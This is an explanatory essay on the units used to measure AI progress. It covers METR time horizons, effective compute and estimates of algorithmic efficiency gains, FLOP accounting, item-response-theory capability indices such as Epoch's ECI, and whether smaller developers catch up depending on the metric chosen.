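Here α is the ability of the AI system, β is the same for all systems, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted successes and failures better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fit.

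In METR's January table, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has one of 60 minutes. Between 2023 and early 2025, leading models thus crossed the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produced a large gain in minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from this stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, but their result suggests that the doublings since early 2025 took more improvement than many of the earlier ones.

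The relationship between human time and difficulty also depends on the type of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a different set of machine learning tasks and estimated time horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimates were about 3.5 minutes and 12 hours. The doubling times were similar, at 4.8 months for WeirdML and a little over 4 months for METR's data since 2023. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run models. Unless the coding jobs take people much longer, human working time alone is a poor predictor of which jobs an agent can do.

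### Human time and compute

If a given increase in compute always lengthened the horizon by the same proportion, developers' spending plans would show how fast agents were likely to improve. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived such a rule from a simple model. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments:

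dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ

E is the compute developers use for experiments, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. A positive b means each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

Let g be the yearly growth rate of a quantity, and let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

After a while, the growth of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experiments, g_A = (λ/b) · g_E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of all research compute R, then C, E and R grow at the same rate, and

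g_Y = γ(1 + λ/b) · g_R

Whitfill and colleagues take as fact that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier γ(1 + λ/b) must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For OpenAI, the two had grown at almost the same rate, so the multiplier was about 1. At that value, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year lengthens the horizon's doubling time from six months to twelve.

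The relation between the two growth rates is constant, but an hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of FLOP. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, if reaching a given horizon took 10^25 FLOP of training one year, it would take about 3 × 10^24 the next.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers each trained models of several sizes by the same methods. The model predicts that plotting the horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how each developer had balanced model size against training data. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It covers only two families,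 the Qwen horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues read OpenAI's projections as showing that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because more of the progress towards it would fall in the slower period.

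The assumption of constant growth now looks doubtful. METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 means that horizons grew 2.3 times as fast as the 207-day trend. If compute growth didn't speed up by the same factor, the multiplier has risen, and past data would be a poor guide to the effect of a slowdown. But the faster growth might also come from the new tasks or the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the multiplier may have changed less than it seems. Compute data alone can't settle this, because the doubt is about the human-time scale.

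The model also leaves researchers out, on the assumption that compute limits progress more than labour does. Whitfill and colleagues show that the same rule holds if the research workforce grows in step with compute. The rule would fail if AI systems took over much of the research and improved algorithms quickly without more compute, and they say their forecasts apply only until then. Their measure of compute covers training and experiments but excludes inference. If agents now reach longer horizons partly because developers let them use more compute on each task, the model attributes that gain to training and algorithms, and so overstates how much training compute increases the horizon in human hours.

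## Can training compute from different years be expressed in one unit?

A training run of 10^25 FLOP involves as much arithmetic in 2026 as in 2023, but it produces a better model because developers have improved their methods and data. Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the physical FLOP used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers call the product *effective compute*, and they measure efficiency relative to a chosen reference year.

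Suppose methods become four times as efficient between 2023 and 2025. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 is then equivalent to 4 × 10^24 "2023 FLOP", the amount a developer would have needed in 2023 to train an equally good model. Like an adjustment for inflation, this conversion needs a reliable rate. Published central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from under 3-fold to 60-fold, and some researchers doubt that a single rate exists.

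### From AlexNet to 2020 FLOP

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained popular open-source models released after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain a year.

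They warned that the factor of 44 might strongly understate the progress, because it describes a capability that already existed in 2012. Matching the best models of 2019 with 2012 methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. The factor for those seven years therefore depends on the target performance, and could be vastly larger than 44 if the target is 2019 performance instead of 2012 performance.

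Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when developers could train transformative AI measured compute in FLOP of a stated base year. She estimated the training compute required with 2020 methods, then lowered the requirement for later years as methods improved. If the requirement is 10^30 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years, it falls to about 3 × 10^28 by 2030. If it halves every year, it falls to about 10^27. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's median date was originally around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been over a decade too late, because she underestimated how fast methods would improve.

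### The formula

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the idea to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's *loss* from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The constants A, B, α and β describe how much loss comes from having too few of either. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow over time:

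N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model appeared and Y₀ is the reference year. The rates α′ and β′ describe how quickly better algorithms make parameters and data go further. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so physical compute C is about 6ND, and effective compute is

C_eff = 6 · N_eff · D_eff = C · e^((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀))

If α′ + β′ is 1.1, effective compute triples each year without any extra hardware and doubles about every seven and a half months.

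Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms double effective compute about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is roughly a 3-fold gain a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Their preferred version of the equation gave a doubling time of 6.1 months, and the median across all the versions they compared was 7.5. They calculated that from 2014 to 2023 better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew by a little over ten orders of magnitude, six of them from physical compute.

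In this formula, the multiplier depends only on the date, not on the size of the training run, the developer or the task. Most objections to effective compute are objections to this simplification.

### Estimates from newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with benchmark scores instead of loss. They gave each model one capability number, using a method that the next section examines, and related it to training compute F:

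capability = k · ln F + b

Here k describes how much extra compute helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b describes the quality of the recipe. The estimates of k come from *families*, sets of models that a developer trains with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. These estimates average 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln F by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, which means using about 6 times as many FLOP. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about 6-fold a year.

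The range around this estimate runs from 1-fold to 50-fold, mainly because k is so uncertain. It comes from only twelve models, in three families from Meta. The LLaMA 2 family gives a rate of 4-fold a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20-fold. A lower k means that compute contributed less to progress, which leaves more for the algorithms to explain. Other methods gave different rates from the same collection of benchmark scores:

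| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Leading models, k from all models | 2.7-fold |
| Models with the best recipes, k from all models | 3.5-fold |
| Leading models, k from three families | 6-fold |
| Models with the best recipes, k from three families | 9-fold |
| Comparing models of similar capability directly | 10-fold (median) |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold |

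Estimating k from all models uses more data but probably gives too high a value. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the estimate attributes some of the effect of better recipes to compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly compares models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the author identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to the logarithms of those compute amounts gives the factor by which the required compute fell each year. The median factor across levels was 16, and a subjectively weighted average was 57, which the title rounds to 60. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

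Direct comparison is easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year, but xAI may just have used its compute less efficiently. One of the index levels in MIRI's analysis gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year for similar reasons.

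Someone who co-authored the 2024 and 2025 studies reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter. He guessed that the rate for all of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He is somewhat reassured that different methods all point to a gain of several times a year. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 2025 study and MIRI both relied on Epoch's estimates of training compute.

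### Matching an old capability and reaching a new one

MIRI measures *catch-up*, or how little training compute developers need to match a capability after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is instead the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the capability is achievable and can learn from the leader's methods.

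They can also learn from the leader's model by *distillation*, the practice Denain described of training small models to imitate larger ones. Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the count includes the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, Epoch AI reports. This is an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency, but DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

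Distillation also makes the conversion work in only one direction. Suppose the largest training run to date used 10^25 FLOP, and a distilled model matches the result with 10^23. A developer couldn't use the same technique with 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^27, because no such model exists to distill from. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for estimating when smaller companies will be able to match today's leading models, but not for estimating how much effective compute a new leading model has.

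It isn't clear how much of the gap between the estimates comes from distillation. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their 2025 analysis, the rate fell from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. They also point out that companies often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, so some of the leading models in the main sample may be distilled.

### Restating a run of 10^25 FLOP

Dividing the compute of a 2023 training run by the cube of the yearly rate restates the run for 2026. The table also shows how long the restated run would take on 1,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

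| Yearly rate | FLOP needed in 2026 to match 10^25 in 2023 | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 10^25 | 290 days |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^22 | 32 hours |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 hours |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2 minutes |

The figures at the 3-fold and 60-fold rates differ by a factor of 8,000. Matching the old model would still take a serious investment at the 3-fold rate, but at the 60-fold rate a hobbyist could do it on one chip in about 32 hours. The published range for the 6-fold estimate alone, 1-fold to 50-fold, would put the 2026 figure between 10^25 and 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

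The bottom row is probably far too low for models from 2023. GPT-4 was the first model in MIRI's data to pass 20 on the index, in March 2023. The compute needed for that score then fell 8.6-fold a year until July 2025. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would fall to 1.6 × 10^22 in three years. The two steepest rates came from levels that models in the data first reached in July 2024 and February 2025. Most of the rates for higher levels cover less than a year, so there is little reason to expect them to last three years.

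The disagreement matters less over short periods. After six months, the 3-fold rate gives a factor of 1.7 and the 60-fold rate a factor of 7.7. The ratio between the two factors grows 20-fold with each further year. After three years, a figure in "2023 FLOP" means little unless the original count, the date and the assumed rate appear beside it.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Even with perfect data, there might be no single rate to find. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small model and removed or replaced improvements one at a time. Together, the tested improvements accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Other papers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test contributed another factor of less than 10, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain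 unexplained.

They found a likely explanation when they varied the amount of compute. They compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, a design that Transformers largely replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute.

Both designs followed a power law:

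L − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C FLOP therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The efficiency gain is that compute divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39 and is about 2.4 times larger for a run ten times larger. The gain would be constant across sizes only if the two exponents were equal.

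Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical training budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain from algorithmic progress of 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might have been only 20-fold. On a log scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, algorithmic progress looks steady partly because developers kept making their training runs larger, and it would slow if they stopped.

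Gundlach and colleagues say the 2024 study's 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times theirs. The real gap seems larger, because the 2024 estimate covers nine years from 2014 and theirs covers eleven. At the 7.5-month doubling time behind the 2024 estimate, the total over eleven years would be about 200,000-fold, nearly 60 times theirs.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate also varies with the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. A definition of effective compute therefore needs a base year and also the method and run size the earlier developer would have used.

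One reply is that the historical data show little sign of this effect. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tests equations in which the scaling exponents change over time. The estimated changes were tiny, and an equation that relied on them alone predicted results about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. But the largest runs also tended to be the most recent, so it is hard to tell whether the newer models did better because of their date or their size. Ho and colleagues themselves warned in 2024 that the 22,000-fold figure ignores scale, and that they had seen no gain even half that large in their data.

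Another reply is that the experiments were very small. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and estimating the gain for 2023 meant extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

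The switch from LSTMs matters less for a restatement from 2023 to 2026, because the leading language models in both years were Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a Transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 and found an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093. With those values, a tenfold larger run raises the gain by only about 11%, so a constant factor would be a fair approximation. But their study stops at 2023, and they note that later changes, such as more reinforcement learning, may depend more on scale.

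### Different tests and different kinds of training

The rate also depends on the task used to measure it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute but scored much higher on the MMLU exam, and estimates 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Both are lower than the 6-fold estimate from the capability index. As with prices, training for well-known tests may inflate the rates from benchmark scores. But loss on ordinary text misses skills that developers add in *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

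Reasoning models are harder to place on this scale because effective training compute attributes their whole improvement to training and leaves out the compute they use to write longer answers. MIRI's analysis does this too, because it uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with 10 times the compute for *pretraining*, the main stage of learning from text. At 3-fold a year, ordinary progress would take about two years to deliver the same gain.

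The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods, which may cause an even larger error. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between companies could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that refers to growth in logs, a 3-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argues that yearly gains do not multiply across years. On this view, three years of 3-fold gains need not make a 27-fold gain, and the cubes in the conversion table are a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar for individual improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured 7.9 times. Some improvements overlap, so a developer who already uses one benefits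 less from adding another.

The best answer to Nesov is to compare models that are many years apart, which avoids compounding. The 700-fold fall for GPT-2's loss covers seven years. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are about five years apart, and Epoch's range of 2-fold to 5-fold a year amounts to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over that time. Large gains therefore build up over several years, at least for matching old models. This doesn't justify compounding a rate measured over a few months, and it supports annual averages nearer to 3-fold than to 60-fold.

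### What counts as one FLOP

Even the physical count behind effective compute can include operations of different precision. Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits. Recent AI chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and an operation at either precision usually counts as one FLOP. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore roughly double the FLOP count of a training run on the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise.

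The compute count for the same model also depends on how the developer uses the hardware. For a model with 10^11 parameters (N) and 10^13 training tokens (D), the usual formula, 6ND, gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can add about 2ND and bring the hardware's total to 8 × 10^24. Without this recalculation, if half of the operations used 8-bit numbers and each of those counted as half a 16-bit operation, the total would be 4.5 × 10^24.

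Outsiders who don't know a model's number of parameters or training tokens often estimate its training compute from the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the developer achieved. Chip makers sometimes advertise a top speed that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. This speed can be twice the ordinary figure, so using it by mistake can double the estimate.

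FLOP counts also leave out some improvements entirely. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations that saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. A developer can use it to train a given model sooner or more cheaply, with the same measured compute.

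## Can a statistical scale of capability serve as the stable unit?

The amount of capability that corresponds to a dollar, a human hour or a FLOP changes from year to year. A capability index avoids these units because researchers can estimate it from test scores alone. In the 2025 study that also estimated a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues placed models on such a scale without using their prices, release dates or training compute. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

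### From many test scores to one number

Because any one benchmark is too hard for some models and too easy for others, an index has to join easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. To do this, Ho and colleagues adapted *item response theory*, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The model is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons, C is an AI model's ability, and D and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point.

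Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes sharply between models whose capability is near its difficulty, but poorly between strong models that all score close to 100%. WeirdML distinguishes between models less sharply, but over a wider range of capability.

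The formula can also be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%, A is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the tests are two units apart. If model B took only the hard test and scored 50%, it is one unit above A and should score about 88% on the easy test, so it can be compared with models that took only that test.

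Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because only models with scores on several benchmarks can link those benchmarks.

### Why someone has to choose the zero and the size of a point

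Predicted test scores depend only on α(C − D), where α is slope, C is ability and D is difficulty, so many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences stay the same. So does multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten. More data can't identify one correct set, just as more thermometer readings can't show whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is correct.

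Researchers therefore fix two values by choice. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, as their anchor, giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The conversion is

ECI = 130 + 20 · (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

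Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and o3 at 2.51. If that version of Claude is the anchor, 20 points correspond to 0.84 of their units, and o3's score converts to 146.7 points, very close to the 146.76 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The leading models' gain of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year.

Two anchors fix where the scale starts and how large a point is on average, but points may still differ in size along the scale, as Lewis objected. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, but that depends on the logistic curve being the right shape. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

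The two curves imply different distances between models. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 90% takes 2.2 units, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4. On the straight line, the first step is more than four times as long as the second. Overlapping tests reduce this problem, since a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. The problem is harder to avoid for the newest models because few benchmarks are hard enough to test them.

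### How far the estimates move

Epoch AI refits the whole index as scores come in, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. The estimates are also less precise than they look in a ranking. In one edition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a value of 149.93, with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. That is a range of about six points, or nearly half a year of progress. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. If the intervals for those two models were as wide, a one-point lead would be weak evidence that Fable 5 was better.

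GPT-5's value in the same edition has no interval because GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the scale's anchors, which are treated as having no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, so uncertainty about the distance between the two anchors becomes uncertainty about the other models' values.

The average pace of progress is more stable than any single value. Ho and colleagues estimated the pace 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Replacing WinoGrande with another anchor benchmark made little difference. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, which may reflect slower early progress as well as poorer data.

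Their method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding any information. This means the scale depends partly on how test designers grouped their questions into benchmarks, a weakness that random dropping doesn't test.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Putting humans on the same scale makes the problem worse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't rank humans above those models on one test and below them on the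 other, so the paper estimates four abilities per model.

Even when people agree on how models rank, the estimated distances between them may surprise users. Many users were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet Ho and colleagues estimated the later step at about 1.0 units and the earlier one at 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable. They also suggest that their estimates for the early models are unreliable.

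### Secure order, uncertain distances

The clearest evidence that a scale can rank models correctly but misstate the distances between them comes from the capability scale that Zhu built to adjust AI prices for quality. Zhu fixed the scale on GPQA Diamond and used ten anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. Each anchor had at least ten scores on each side of July 2024, and newer models still got different scores on it. Zhu estimated the anchors' difficulties and slopes first and kept them fixed while placing everything else, so any fault in an anchor would affect the whole scale.

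Zhu then checked whether each anchor worked the same way for models from different years. If two models have the same estimated ability but the newer one does consistently better on one benchmark, its developer may have trained it on the questions. Six of the nine anchors that allowed this test showed such differences. Leaked questions would explain them, but so could other differences between models from different years.

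A better test would compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication. For seven of the ten anchors, almost every model came afterwards, so there was no earlier group to compare. Some suspicion is reasonable because developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

Leaving out the six suspect anchors barely changed the order of the 496 models. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But with the estimated abilities taken at face value, the quality-adjusted fall in prices shrank from 59% a year to 32%.

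A small example shows how this can happen. Models A and B are already on sale, and C is new.

| Model | Price | Ability, first scale | Ability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $10 | 1 | 2 |
| C | $10 | 2 | 3 |

The models rank in the same order on both scales, with C one unit above B. On the first scale, the price of the older models doubles with each unit of ability, so C would have cost $20 at the old rates. It costs $10, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. On the second scale, the price doubles every two units, so one unit multiplies it by √2. C would have cost about $14 at the old rates, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen only 29%.

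Doubling every number on a scale would not change the result, because the price premium per unit would halve, but stretching the scale unevenly can change it. In Zhu's data, the average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the suspect anchors, but removing the anchors halved the price premium per standard deviation.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate changed much less under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, and the interval for the difference included zero. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. Zhu's own audit had also selected the six anchors, so the exercise doesn't prove that they were contaminated.

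Still, it is a serious warning about how people validate an index. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's across 504 models, which is good evidence that the two scales rank models similarly but much weaker evidence about how much stronger one model is than another. Ho and colleagues did test the distances between models by dropping benchmarks at random, but this might not reveal a fault shared by the few benchmarks that connect one generation of models to the next.

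Claims that progress is speeding up need a scale on which a unit represents the same difference in capability throughout. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, an acceleration of 1.95 times. Moving the scale's zero or resizing all its units equally would not change that ratio, but stretching only the upper half would make steady progress look like acceleration. Their detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

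### Whether poorer developers catch up depends on the metric

Distances on the scale also matter when people ask whether small developers are catching up with large ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two measures of the same models can lead to opposite answers in the long run.

They compare two developers. The poorer one spends the same amount every year but benefits from better chips and algorithms, so its effective compute grows as a^t · C₀. The richer one also spends more each year, and its effective compute grows faster, as b^t · C₀. If P(C) is the performance reached with effective compute C, the gap after t years is

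P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀), with b > a > 1

They call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero, whatever the starting point and growth rates, and "mighty" otherwise. They assume P is smooth and never falls as compute rises.

Any metric with an upper limit is meek, meaning that the scores of richer and poorer developers eventually converge. All the scores rise towards the same ceiling, and richer developers get there sooner. This is true of any benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, whatever skill it tests.

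A metric with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C approaches zero. The theorem also requires that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually moves in only one direction.

The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. If two developers' compute grows in proportion to a^t and b^t, the logs are t · log a and t · log b, each plus a constant, and the difference between them still grows every year. After taking the log again, the difference settles at log(log b / log a). If b is the square of a, that is log 2, or about 0.69. The gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by just 0.69 when compute C goes from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

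Hardly any unbounded metric in common use grows that slowly, so the long-run answer depends largely on whether the metric is bounded. Accuracy is bounded, but the "number of nines", defined as −log₁₀ of the error rate, is not. An accuracy of 99% has two nines and 99.9% has three.

Suppose both developers start at a 90% success rate, and each 1,000-fold rise in effective compute cuts the error rate tenfold. The richer developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, so its success rate gains a nine every three years, reaching 99% and then 99.9%. The poorer developer's effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, so its success rate gains a nine every six years.

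| Year | Poorer developer | Richer developer | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 99% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.1 | 2 |

After 12 years, the poorer developer has almost caught up in accuracy, but it is further behind than ever when measured in nines. A user who asks a few questions a day would barely notice the difference. A company that runs a million unsupervised tasks would get about 1,000 errors from the poorer developer's model and 10 from the other.

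The steady gain in nines follows from a simple picture of how models answer questions. Suppose an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, and each is right with probability e^(−L), independently of the others. L is the part of the model's loss that more compute can remove, and it follows a power law, L = A · C^(−α). The accuracy is then e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is about LT, so

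log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

Multiplying compute by a given factor therefore always adds the same number of nines. Real errors aren't independent, and progress may be much slower than in the table. With a typical exponent for language models, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, adding another nine would take about 3 million times as much.

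They find the same split in METR's data on long tasks, where the success rate on tasks of a fixed length can't exceed 100% but the length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. If a task consists of many independent steps, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length a model can manage at the same success rate.

The theorems describe the very long run, and a gap that eventually closes can widen first. With the growth rates in the paper's code, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and falls below one point around 2037. The code assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's more recent doubling times are shorter, which would make both dates earlier. The dates also depend on every developer getting the same improvements in chips and algorithms. If leading companies keep some of their methods secret,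 the others will take longer to catch up.

Risk can rise even as the failure rate falls. Fogelson and colleagues point out that each failure may do more harm as models become more capable. If failures become half as frequent each year but three times as damaging, expected harm grows by 50% a year.

### Multiples of compute as a natural unit

Several of these measures rise with the logarithm of compute, gaining a fixed amount whenever compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. The number of nines follows this pattern, as do Elo ratings, which chess players use, in several games that researchers have trained AI systems to play. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their capability index. A fixed multiplication of effective compute is therefore the best candidate for a natural unit of scaling.

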